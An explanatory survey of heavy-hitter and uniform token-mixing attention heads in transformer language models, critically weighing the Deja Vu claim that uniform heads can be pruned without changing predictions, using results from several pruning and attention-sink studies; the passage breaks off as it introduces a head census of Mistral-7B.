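# Heavy-hitter and uniform token-mixing attention heads in language models, and what pruning them does to predictions

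## Attention heads, the next token, and what it means to remove a head

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network. Attention heads are the parts that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head gives every token so far a weight, takes a weighted average of information about those tokens, and adds the result to the model's running state for the current token. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of 32 layers (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*).

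A heavy-hitter head puts most of its attention weight on a few tokens, while a uniform token-mixing head spreads its weight almost evenly over the context. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) drew this contrast in *Deja Vu* and argued that a model can skip the uniform heads without changing its prediction. If so, much of the computation in each attention layer is unnecessary, and skipping it would make the model faster. Judging the claim requires some background, partly because researchers do several different things when they "remove" a head.

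### One head, one new token

Suppose the context holds $N$ tokens and the model is about to predict the next one. At a given layer, each token $j$ has a vector $x_j$, a row of $d$ numbers holding whatever the earlier layers have worked out about it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, set out what one head does with these vectors. It first multiplies them by three matrices, $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$, whose entries come from training:

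$$q = x_N W^Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W^K, \qquad v_j = x_j W^V$$

The query $q$ comes from the current token alone. Every token in the context, including the current one, supplies a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The head compares the query with each key to get a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{s_m}}$$

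Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing large enough to cause numerical problems. The weights $\alpha_j$ are positive and sum to one. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a modest gap between them produces very uneven weights. With eight tokens and equal scores, each weight is 1/8. If one score is 4.53 and the other seven are 0, that token gets a weight of 0.93 and the others get 0.01 each.

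The head then mixes the values and projects the mixture back to the model's full width:

$$z = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j v_j, \qquad a = z\,W^O$$

The vector $z$ has few entries (64 in the original transformer, against a model width of 512), so the output matrix $W^O$ maps it to $d$ numbers that the layer can add to $x_N$. If the weights are equal, $z$ is the average of all the value vectors, and if one token has a weight of 0.93, $z$ is close to a copy of that token's value vector. The weights alone don't determine the magnitude of $z$, because value vectors differ in magnitude and can cancel one another.

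The running vector to which every head and feed-forward network adds its output is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the current token's stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Textbooks usually describe a layer as joining the outputs of all its heads end to end and multiplying once by a big output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this equals giving each head its own slice of that matrix and adding up the results. Liu and colleagues write a layer with skipped heads in just this way:

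$$\text{attention output} = \sum_{i \in S} z_i\, W^O_i$$

where $S$ is the set of heads that the model keeps. Skipping a head means leaving one term out of a sum, and nothing else in that layer has to change.

Heads' outputs are summed, but their effects are not independent. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that the output matrix can make two heads' contributions cancel. Dropping one of those heads would leave the other's contribution uncancelled. Dropping a head also changes the queries, keys and values in later layers, which are computed from the stream.

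### The last row and the full matrix

The weights for one query form a row of $N$ numbers. The rows for all $N$ tokens in a text form an $N \times N$ matrix, with zeros above the diagonal because a token cannot draw on tokens that come after it.

In training, the whole text is already available, so the model computes all the rows of the attention matrix at once. It makes a prediction at every position, and the training loss averages over all of them, so every row matters. During generation, the model produces one token, appends it to the text, and needs only one new row. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the model stores them in memory, in what is called the KV cache, and reuses them. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the full matrix has 500,500 weights that can differ from zero, of which 1,000 are in the last row.

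Processing the user's prompt is closer to training because the model computes all the prompt's rows and fills the cache in one pass. Most tests that score a model on existing text also use a single pass.

This distinction matters for the claim about uniform heads, which concerns the token being predicted and hence the last row of the attention matrix. A head can spread its attention evenly in the last row but concentrate it sharply in a row fifty tokens back. If a model skips the head only for the new token, the cached results of that earlier, concentrated attention remain. If an experimenter deletes the head from a whole pass, every earlier token also loses its contribution, and heads in later layers then read altered keys and values. Evidence from one setting therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

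### Putting a number on "spread out"

Attention entropy measures how evenly a row of weights is spread:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$$

With natural logarithms, $H$ is measured in nats. It is zero when one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\ln N$, when all weights are equal. The effective support, $e^H$, is easier to picture because it is the number of tokens that would give the same entropy if they shared the weight equally.

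For eight tokens at 1/8 each, $H = \ln 8 = 2.08$ nats and the effective support is 8 tokens. For the lopsided row, the weight of 0.93 contributes 0.067 nats and the seven weights of 0.01 contribute 0.046 each, so $H$ is 0.39 nats and the effective support is about 1.48 tokens.

Raw entropy grows with the length of the context. A support of 8 covers every token in an eight-token text but only 0.1% of the tokens in a text of 8,000. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides $H$ by $\ln N$, which puts every row on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, a support of 8 scores 1 in the short text and 0.23 in the long one. The paper also found only a weak correlation between attention entropy and uncertainty about the next token (−0.19 over 97,995 tokens), so the two are not the same measure. Its entropy figures describe layers and can't identify a uniform head, because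 they are computed after averaging the weights of all heads in a layer. For example, two heads that each put all their weight on a different single token have zero entropy each, but their average has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

Averaging over rows causes similar confusion, because the first token in a text can attend only to itself, the second to two tokens, and so on. A head with even weights in all eight rows of our short text has an entropy of 2.08 nats in its last row but only 1.33 on average.

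*Contribution Weights* (2026) reports an average entropy of 1.21 nats over the heads of an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, or 2.61 nats with the first token left out. These correspond to supports of about 3.4 and 13.6 tokens. The difference comes from an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives much of the attention weight though it carries little meaning. Whether a head counts as concentrated can therefore depend on whether the sink is included.

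### Zeroing and mean replacement

Leaving a head's term out of the sum is the same as setting its output to zero, so this method is called zeroing, or zero ablation. An efficient model does this when it skips a head. The common alternative, mean replacement, replaces the head's output with a fixed vector, which is the head's average output over some reference texts.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, distinguishes zeroing a head from replacing its output with the mean. A head's output is its average plus a deviation that depends on the input, $z(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Zeroing removes both terms, while mean replacement removes only $\delta(x)$. The difference could matter a great deal for a uniform head, because its output is an average over the whole context and may well change little from one text to the next. If so, mean replacement would do almost no harm,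 while zeroing would remove a near-constant vector that later layers have always received.

The usual objection to zeroing is that second kind of harm. The later layers receive a state unlike any that occurred in training and may make errors for that reason alone. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes experiments with both methods in which the reduced model needed more of its parts to keep performing well when the rest were zeroed.

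Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component can do damage. In deletion, information about the input is lost. In spoofing, the replacement value itself misleads later layers. To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. They tested this on a task in which GPT-2-small has to finish sentences with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much harm as zeroing and 33.0% as much as mean replacement, so most of the harm from zeroing that component came from the choice of zero as the replacement value.

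The choice of method matters less when the heads are important. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the methods on the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Zeroing them cut performance by 40.6% and mean replacement cut it by 36.3%, a difference well within the spread between runs. Zeroing five random heads cut performance by about 6%, with a spread just as large. These results would be consistent if deletion dominates for heads that do a lot and spoofing dominates for heads that do little, where one would expect to find skippable heads.

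Li and Janson prove that replacing a head's output with the best constant never does more harm than replacing it with zero, the mean, or anything else that ignores the input. So if zeroing a fixed head leaves the loss on some text unchanged, the head was dispensable there, but if zeroing does harm, the result is ambiguous until someone tries a gentler replacement. Current work often starts with a gentler replacement. For example, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) replaces heads with their mean output just before the output projection, at every position, and measures the change in loss over 10,000 web documents.

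### The same heads always, or a fresh choice each time

Static pruning removes the same heads for every input, while other methods choose different heads for different inputs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues pick a new set of heads for each input text and zero them throughout that text. Liu and colleagues define a small set of heads and neurons for each generation step, so the set can change from one token to the next. They call this input-dependent set contextual sparsity.

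Even if pruning works when the heads are chosen anew for each input, removing the same heads for every input may not. Liu and colleagues confirmed that different examples used different heads, so a head that is useless for one sentence may be needed for the next. In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar variation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the same head's entropy could stay near zero on one input and fluctuate on another. They measured entropy on a coarse attention matrix that grouped tokens into blocks, so the result is better evidence that a head's type changes with the text than of how much it changes. "Uniform" therefore best describes how a head behaves on a particular token.

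### Two yardsticks

Perplexity starts from the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text. Take the negative logarithm of each probability, average over the text, and exponentiate:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_t)\Big)$$

where $w_t$ is the $t$-th of $T$ tokens. Lower is better. Liu and colleagues give 10.82 for OPT-175B, a large open model from Meta, on the WikiText dataset, which is the score of a model that on average spreads its bets evenly over about eleven tokens. Perplexity registers every small shift in probability. It is also an average over a great many tokens, most of them unremarkable, and a head that matters for one token in a thousand could disappear without moving it much.

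Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gives the right option the highest probability. The most common test is MMLU, which has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. A tolerance of one percentage point is about 140 questions. Accuracy ignores any change that leaves the same option most probable. It is also measured in a single pass over the question, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that pruning can damage generation more easily, since zeroing one wrongly chosen head can ruin the rest of the output.

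Neither yardstick directly checks whether the model would have written the same next token, which is what "without changing the prediction" most naturally means.

### What skipping a head saves

Skipping a head avoids computing its query, scores, weighted sum and output projection. It also avoids fetching the head's weights from memory, which saves more time during generation because the processor has to fetch the model's weights again for every new token. Liu and colleagues calculated the times for OPT-175B spread over eight GPUs. Reading a 128-token prompt and generating 128 tokens each take about 18 milliseconds of arithmetic. Moving data through memory takes about 21 milliseconds for the prompt (330 gigabytes) and 2,600 milliseconds for generation (41 terabytes).

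The attention layers account for only about a third of this traffic, and the feed-forward networks account for the rest. In the same study, attention took 13 of the 40 milliseconds needed to generate one token. Skipping half of all heads would therefore save at most 6.5 milliseconds, or 16%, before counting the time spent deciding which heads to skip. That time can cancel the whole saving. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got their best results by ranking heads on the size of their outputs, which requires computing those outputs first. Liu and colleagues instead trained small networks to predict the important heads in advance.

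Savings in the KV cache depend on how heads are removed. With static pruning, the removed head's keys and values never need storing. When heads are chosen separately for each token, a later token may use a head that was skipped earlier, and that head's cache will lack the earlier token's key and value. Liu and colleagues handle this by storing the token's input vector for the skipped heads and computing the missing keys and values if a later token needs them. In many recent models, several heads also share one set of keys and values. Llama-3-8B shares them among groups of four heads, so its cache shrinks only when all four heads in a group are removed.

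## The study that named heavy-hitter and uniform heads

The two terms come from a figure in a paper that Liu and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023. They gave a model the words "This fruit shipping company provide different vehicle options like car and", after which the next token should be "Truck", and plotted the attention weights of heads 42, 43 and 44 from the same layer. Heads 42 and 44, which they called heavy-hitter heads, put heavy weight on particular words, "like" and "shipping". Head 43, which they called a uniform token-mixing head, spread its weight fairly evenly.

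They then wrote that selecting only the heavy-hitter heads does not affect the prediction, because "uniform heads do not model or encode important token interactions". They called this unsurprising, and the intuition is easy to follow. To predict "Truck", a model needs to detect that the sentence lists vehicles and that the company ships goods. Heads 42 and 44 attend mostly to words that indicate this, while head 43 roughly averages over all the words.

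But the picture shows only where the three heads put their weight. Liu and colleagues give no result for this sentence with head 43 removed, or with head 42 removed for comparison. The caption names neither the model nor the layer, and three heads are a tiny sample, since OPT-175B, the largest OPT model they tested, has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers. The intuition is also uncertain, because an average over all the words could give later layers rough information about the sentence's topic. The claim therefore needs support from the paper's other experiments. Several of them skip heads, but they choose the heads differently.

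### Keeping the heads with the largest outputs

In their basic test, Liu and colleagues ran the model twice on each input. In the first pass, they recorded which heads and feed-forward neurons gave outputs with a large norm. A head's output norm is the length of the vector it produces. In the second pass, they used only the heads and neurons recorded for that input. They ran the test on OPT models with 30, 66 and 175 billion parameters, using data such as WikiText and OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

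The two passes gave similar predictions or scores on every task. On average, the second pass could leave out up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the neurons. Liu and colleagues put the combined figure at around 85%, which would cut the parameters in use for any one input about sevenfold. Feed-forward networks hold two thirds of the parameters, so 80% and 95% would combine to 90%, which suggests that the separate figures are probably best cases.

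This is evidence that a small set of heads is enough for each input. The method saves no time, because it runs every head in a first pass and uses their outputs to choose which to keep. A practical system would have to predict which heads to keep before running them.

Liu and colleagues tested a way to predict, with little computation, which heads and neurons a token needs. They fed the token's original embedding, a vector that is the same whatever the surrounding text, to every layer, recorded which heads and neurons gave large outputs, and then ran the model with only those. Accuracy fell even when half of the components were skipped. Which heads produce large outputs therefore depends on what the token has picked up from its context, so a fixed list of useful heads for the word "and" would not work.

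### Predicting the heads in advance

Liu and colleagues instead trained a small two-layer neural network for each attention layer to predict which heads will be important. Each network's only input is the current token's vector, which after the first few layers already carries information from earlier tokens. To get training examples, they ran the full model on 500 random texts from C4, a collection of web pages, and labelled a head as important when its output passed a threshold. The predictions were correct about 93% of the time in the middle layers and nearly 99% in the early and late ones.

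Speed was the harder problem. Standard nearest-neighbour search software could make the same selection, but it needs 4 to 10 milliseconds, while one feed-forward block of OPT-175B takes 0.2 milliseconds on eight GPUs. Even a fast predictor adds delay if the layer has to wait for it. Liu and colleagues therefore had each predictor use the current layer's input to choose heads for the next layer while the current layer is still computing.

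This works because the token's vector changes little from one layer to the next. In OPT-175B, the cosine similarity between consecutive layers is about 0.99 from the second layer on, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the residual stream being much longer than the vector a block adds to it. They found that the added vector is nearly perpendicular to the stream, so by Pythagoras, a similarity of 0.99 corresponds to an added vector about one seventh as long as the stream.

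If the system skips a head at "car", a later token that uses that head can still read from "car", because the system can rebuild the missing keys and values from saved vectors. Most of the extra work is loading the head's weight matrices. Skipping a head therefore removes only its contribution to the current token, which closely matches the claim about uniform heads.

### What happened to the predictions

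The cleanest test of heads alone is a version of OPT-175B that skips about half of its heads and leaves the feed-forward networks intact.

| Test | All heads | About half the heads |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText (perplexity) | 10.82 | 10.87 |
| C4 (perplexity) | 7.72 | 7.74 |
| CB | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| COPA | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Lambada | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| PIQA | 81.0% | 80.6% |
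| RTE | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Winogrande | 72.6% | 72.5% |

Perplexity on WikiText rose by 0.4%, and most accuracies barely moved. But some of these tests could hardly show damage. For example, the full model scores 35% on CB, a three-way choice, which is close to guessing. The paper's table also lists the same C4 perplexity, 7.7393, for the model with pruned heads and for one with thinned feed-forward networks and all its heads, so one of the two may be a copying error.

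The largest drop is on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The drop amounts to three of the test's 277 questions and means nothing by itself, but RTE scores also fell in the paper's two other models. OPT-66B went from 60.3% to 58.8% at 50% sparsity, and BLOOM, a large multilingual model, went from 61.7% to 60.6% with half of its heads and 30% of its neurons skipped. RTE is the only test on which all three models' scores fell.

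Half the heads is well short of the 80% in the two-pass test, presumably because a predictor that is right 93% of the time will sometimes drop a head that matters.

With both heads and neurons pruned, OPT-175B kept its average accuracy until 75% of the model was inactive, whether or not the prompt included worked examples. At that level it generated text 1.8 to 2 times as fast as Nvidia's optimised FasterTransformer library and 4.8 to 6 times as fast as the widely used Hugging Face software. These speeds were measured on one request at a time, with prompts of 128 to 1,024 tokens. Much of the gain must come from the feed-forward networks, which account for two thirds of the memory traffic. In a separate benchmark of the attention layer, the sparse code ran faster than the ordinary code as long as it used less than about 80% of the layer.

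Servers usually process requests in batches. The GPU then has to load every neuron that any request in the batch uses, and in Liu and colleagues' design it has to do the same for heads. They found that the number of heads and neurons in use grew more slowly than the batch size, which suggests that some are used for many inputs and others for few. They proposed grouping similar requests to take advantage of this.

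### Output norm is not evenness

All these experiments select heads by the norm of their output, and no experiment in the paper removes heads because their attention is even. Liu and colleagues state that the two criteria are "highly correlated" and promise a detailed explanation in the next section, but that section doesn't contain one. It finds that what a whole attention or feed-forward block adds to the residual stream has a much smaller norm than the stream itself, and suggests that one reason may be that many heads have small outputs. This comparison doesn't use attention weights, and none of the paper's fourteen figures plots evenness of attention against output norm.

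This leaves a gap in the argument. If some uniform heads had large outputs and some heavy-hitter heads had small ones, the two-pass test would keep those uniform heads and drop those heavy-hitter heads, and its results would look just as good. Some correlation between uniform attention and small outputs is plausible, because averaging many different value vectors lets them partly cancel. But Liu and colleagues' theory, in which a head pulls a token's vector towards those of similar tokens, explains why attention might concentrate and doesn't determine how large the head's output will be.

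If the claimed correlation meant that uniform heads and small-output heads were the same heads, about four in five heads would have to look like head 43 for any given token. In the figure, one in three does. *Deja Vu* doesn't count the uniform heads in a whole layer or model. The best-known restatement of the claim, in *SparseLoRA* (2025), doesn't either, and its figure also shows three heads on a single sample.

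### Heavy-hitter heads and heavy-hitter tokens

"Heavy hitter" more commonly refers to tokens than to heads. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) used it this way in *H2O*, which shares five authors with *Deja Vu*. They added up the attention each token receives during generation and found that a few tokens collect most of it. OPT-30B kept its accuracy on six tasks when the KV cache held only those tokens and the most recent ones, at 20% of its normal size, but accuracy collapsed when the researchers masked the heavy hitters. In the attention matrix, a heavy-hitter token is a column with a large sum, while a heavy-hitter head is one whose current row is concentrated. A head that always attends to the previous token has perfectly concentrated rows, yet no token collects more than one row's worth of weight. Conversely, a head can make the first token a heavy hitter by giving it 30% of the weight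 every time, while spreading the other 70% over hundreds of tokens. The masking result in *H2O* therefore doesn't show whether a model can skip its uniform heads.

Zhang and colleagues counted an attention weight as negligible if it was below 1% of the largest weight in its row, and found that over 95% of weights were negligible in almost all layers of an OPT model reading WikiText. A perfectly even row has no negligible weights. If they computed this figure separately for each head, and four in five heads were even, it could be at most about 20%, or about 60% if they also counted the zeros for later tokens. The reported 95% would then mean that either far fewer than four in five heads are even, or "uniform" has to include heads that put a large share on one token and spread the rest. If they averaged the heads first, the figure is weaker evidence, because the average can look sparse even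 when many heads are even.

### Later methods that choose heads for each token

Later researchers have built several other systems that choose heads as the model runs. These help check how far the *Deja Vu* results extend to other models, but most have the same gap, because they select heads by something other than evenness.

Akhauri, AbouElhamayed and colleagues (2024), in *ShadowLLM*, questioned whether output norm is even the right measure of importance. They compared it with a score that also uses the gradient, which measures how fast the model's loss $L$ changes as the head's output $z$ changes:

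$$\text{norm score} = \lVert z \rVert_2, \qquad \text{gradient score} = \Big\lVert z \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} \Big\rVert_1$$

The multiplication is entry by entry, and the outer bars add up the absolute values. The result roughly estimates how much the loss would change if the head were removed. Suppose an output has two entries and the gradient is (0, 2), so that only the second entry matters. An output of (4, 0) has a norm of 4 and a gradient score of 0, while an output of (0, 0.5) has a norm of 0.5 and a gradient score of 1. Pruning by norm would therefore keep the first output and remove the second, even though only the second matters to the loss.

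Nobody can compute the gradient during generation, since it requires knowing the right answer, so Akhauri and colleagues trained a predictor for it. They used a single predictor that reads the output of the first attention layer and chooses heads and neurons for the whole model. With half of OPT-13B inactive, they compared it with their own reimplementation of the *Deja Vu* approach:

| OPT-13B | Average accuracy, seven tests | Time |
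|---|---|---|
| Full model | 58.32% | 2,609 ms |
| Same components removed for every input | 55.34% | 2,014 ms |
| *Deja Vu*-style predictors | 59.28% | 2,981 ms |
| *ShadowLLM* | 61.19% | 2,562 ms |

Choosing heads separately for each input beat a fixed choice by four to six points, which supports the idea that different inputs need different heads. Akhauri and colleagues also ranked the heads of OPT-1.3B on 5,000 inputs and found that the ranks shifted considerably between inputs, especially in the early and late layers.

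The other numbers need more care. Two models with half their parts switched off beat the full model, which should not happen. Akhauri and colleagues trained the predictors on 2,720 examples from the same seven tests, so the predictors may have learned which heads suit those tests. The timings are also less favorable than the original ones. In this implementation, the *Deja Vu*-style model was slower than the full model. Its predictors added only about 2% to the arithmetic in OPT-1.3B, but launching them at many layers made the model 25% slower than one with a fixed set of the same size.

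#### Heads alone, in more models

*Polar Sparsity* (Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct follow-up on heads. Shrestha and colleagues kept the heads with the largest output norms in each layer, set the others to zero, and measured perplexity on part of WikiText. With 30% of heads active, perplexity rose by 5% for OPT-66B, which is close to what Liu and colleagues would predict, but by 37.4% for OPT-6.7B. Shrestha and colleagues think the number of heads explains the difference, because 30% of a layer is about 22 heads in the large model and about 10 in the small one. The 80% figure comes from very large models, and a small model can't be pruned as heavily without a larger rise in perplexity.

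They then trained a one-layer predictor for each attention layer except the first, which always ran in full. For several models, they looked for the smallest share of heads that roughly preserved average accuracy. They left the feed-forward networks of the LLaMA models intact, so those results concern heads only. In the OPT models, they also skipped neurons.

| Model | Heads active | Average of nine tests | RTE | MMLU |
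|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 50% | 53.1 → 52.4 | 55.2 → 52.7 | 26.5 → 25.2 |
| OPT-66B | 30% | 57.0 → 56.0 | 60.3 → 59.2 | 26.3 → 26.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 50% | 60.8 → 59.4 | 62.8 → 55.2 | 41.8 → 35.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 50% | 64.7 → 63.3 | 65.3 → 57.8 | 52.1 → 47.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 62.5% | 72.4 → 71.2 | 69.7 → 72.9 | 75.3 → 73.2 |

Shrestha and colleagues describe the average loss as within 1%, though their table puts it between 0.7 and 1.4 points. Losses also varied widely between tests. With half of its heads, LLaMA-2-7B lost 7.6 points on RTE and 6.2 on MMLU, but almost nothing on most of the other tests. With five worked examples in the prompt, its MMLU score fell from 45.8% to 38.1%. RTE scores fell in all three of Liu and colleagues' models and in four of these five, so the drop now looks less like noise. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that harder tests need more heads.

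MMLU also shows why OPT loses little accuracy when pruned. OPT-66B scores 26% on it, and guessing scores 25%, so its score has almost no room to fall. On tests like this, the models in *Deja Vu* can easily achieve "no loss of accuracy". The LLaMA models answer more questions correctly before pruning, and their accuracy falls further after it.

LLaMA-3.1-70B needed the largest share of active heads, despite its size. Its heads share keys and values in groups, and Shrestha and colleagues switched whole groups on or off, so an important head could be switched off because the other heads in its group had small outputs.

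When OPT-66B handled many requests at once, few neurons outside the early layers could be skipped, because at least one request needed nearly every neuron there. Heads avoid this problem if the software is written to run different heads for different requests, which is possible because each request has its own keys and values. This made LLaMA-2 up to 1.85 times as fast and LLaMA-3.1-70B 1.51 times as fast in large batches, with little benefit in small ones.

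Their system computes queries, keys and values for every head and skips only the weighted sum, to keep the cache complete. They criticise the earlier approach because skipping the keys and values can leave later tokens without context. Liu and colleagues' saved vectors are meant to prevent that, but they require more memory accesses. For the question about predictions, both designs remove the head's contribution to the current token.

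#### Letting training decide

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WIDE*, dropped importance scores altogether. For each token, a small network called a router decides whether to run or skip each group of heads and each group of neurons. They trained the routers directly on the model's ability to predict text, with a penalty for missing a target level of sparsity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 20\,\Big|\,\text{target} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(s_{\text{attention}} + s_{\text{feed-forward}}\big)\Big|$$

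Here $s$ is the average share of groups that the routers skip. Only the total matters, so the routers can skip more groups in some places than in others. The keys and values stay complete, as in *Polar Sparsity*.

With a target of 25% and the rest of Llama-3.1-8B frozen, perplexity on WikiText rose from 7.71 to 8.49 and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 71.6% to 70.1%. At 50%, perplexity rose to 14.15 and accuracy fell to 61.8%, a steep loss for a method that trains its choices end to end. At 75%, by contrast, OPT-175B kept its accuracy. The Llama model is far smaller, and the activation function in its feed-forward networks leaves fewer neurons near zero, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the heads, but it does rule out treating the OPT numbers as typical. Other methods did worse at 50%. One that could only skip a token's entire attention or feed-forward block reached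 a perplexity of 96, and the best method with a fixed choice reached 21.8.

The routers' choices are more informative about heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, Hu and colleagues found that the routers skipped attention and feed-forward computation at a ratio of 5.9 to 1 when the target was 10%. If the routers hit that target exactly, they skipped about 17% of the attention groups and 3% of the feed-forward groups. The ratio shrank to 1.3 to 1 at a target of 70%. So for any given token, skipping some heads does less harm than skipping any other part of the model, but the number of such heads is limited. This result agrees with the broad idea in *Deja Vu*, though the result doesn't show that the skipped heads are the uniform ones.

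Skipping hurt generation more than multiple choice. With half of Qwen3-14B skipped and only the routers trained, the average multiple-choice score fell from 73.6% to 69.0%. On three tests where the model has to write its answer, covering instructions, code and school maths, the average fell from 84.8% to 71.5%. This fits Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' warning about generation. *Deja Vu*'s tables contain no generation tests.

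#### Do heads need choosing afresh?

*Deja Vu* assumes that the heads worth keeping change with the input, but this seems to vary between model families. *Elastic Attention* (2026) uses a router to switch each head between attending to the whole context and attending to a sparse part of it. In Qwen3, certain heads stayed in the same mode whatever the task. In Llama-3.1, no head attended to the whole context on every task, and the pattern depended on the input. A fixed list of heads might therefore work reasonably well for Qwen3 and badly for Llama-3.1, although skipping a head is a more drastic change than making it attend to less of the context.

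The method in *From Rigid to Dynamic* is the closest of these to the contrast in the fruit-shipping picture, because it sorts heads by attention entropy while the model reads a prompt. But it uses the entropies to set budgets for a sparse first pass over long texts, so it doesn't test whether a model can do without its high-entropy heads.

DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, has 64 "indexer" heads that choose which tokens the main attention will read. *MISA* (2026) tests a router that activates only some of these heads for each input, while the model tries to find a planted piece of text in a context of up to 128,000 tokens. With one or two active heads, the model missed many of the targets. Four heads still fell short at the longest lengths, eight matched all 64, and sixteen were no better than eight. Per-input selection works there, but indexer heads pick tokens for other heads rather than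 adding information to the residual stream.

Finally, some researchers build head selection into the model during training. In *Mixture of Attention Heads* (2022), a routing network scores the available heads for each token, runs the few with the highest scores, and adds their outputs using learned weights. *MoH* (2024) applies the same idea without adding parameters, and *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026) analyses newer designs in which each token activates $K$ of $H$ query heads. Shrestha and colleagues note that the 2022 and 2024 designs improved accuracy and reduced theoretical computation but did not run faster in practice. These models are also weak evidence about the models that the claim about uniform heads concerns, which trained with every head switched on, because a model that trains with a router can learn to put what each token needs into the heads that the router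 will pick.

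## Counts of concentrated and uniform heads across whole models

The fruit-shipping picture covers three heads in one layer. A proper count would compute the entropy of the last row of weights for every head in a model, on many texts, and plot the results. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did nearly this for three small models. Other researchers have measured related things in larger models, such as how far back each head attends or which tokens it gives the most weight. Attention sinks complicate all of these surveys because they can take up more than half of a model's attention weight.

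### Attention sinks

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term "attention sink". Averaged over 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first token, except in the two lowest layers. According to a survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. The survey defines a sink as a token that draws heavy attention but carries little information, because tokens that are important to the prediction can draw heavy attention too.

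The usual measure is the first-token sink score, which is the weight that a head gives the first token, averaged over all $T$ rows of its attention matrix:

$$\text{sink score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha_{i,1}$$

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) scored each head using the weights $\alpha_{i,1}$ that each token $i$ gives to token 1. They counted a head as having a sink if its score was above 0.3 on texts of 64 tokens. They ran this count on ordinary text, random tokens, and a single token repeated 64 times.

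| Heads with a sink | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Softmax encourages sinks because it makes the weights sum to one, so a head must give out all its weight even when no token matches its query. If the scores were about equal, the head would mix the tokens uniformly, but if a sink token always gets a high score and has a very small value vector, the head can put its weight there and add almost nothing. Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by training models with sigmoid attention, which doesn't force the weights to sum to one, and found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters.

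The first token suits the role of attention sink because it can attend only to itself, so nothing later in the text affects its vector. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that from the second layer on, this vector is much longer than those of other tokens, while the key and value made from it are much shorter. The first token still gets high scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) also reports unusually small value vectors at the first token in Llama-3.1-8B. Many models start every text with a special beginning-of-sequence token, but *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports sinks at the first position even in models that have no such token.

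Heavy-hitter heads are defined only by how concentrated their attention weights are, so a head that puts 95% of its weight on an empty first token counts as one. Such a head may contribute less than a uniform head. The heavy-hitter heads in Liu and colleagues' figure attended to informative words, but many of the concentrated heads in a whole model do not.

A sink score also can't separate concentrated heads from even ones. Suppose a head gives the first of 64 tokens a weight of 0.3, the threshold for having a sink, and splits the rest equally. Its entropy is 3.51 nats, an effective support of about 33 tokens, or half the text. In very short texts, even a perfectly uniform head passes the threshold, because early tokens can attend to only a few tokens. Its score is 0.34 on eight tokens and 0.07 on 64. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026)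 found that weight on the first token and evenness over the rest of the text varied independently when the model's design changed. The design with less weight on the first token relied more heavily on the end of its context.

### A census of Mistral-7B

The most detailed count, from November 2026, is in Oskin's *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, which examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four novels. The windows gave 102,400 queries, each a token attending to the text before it. For each head and query, Oskin sorted the attention weight by its position relative to the query.

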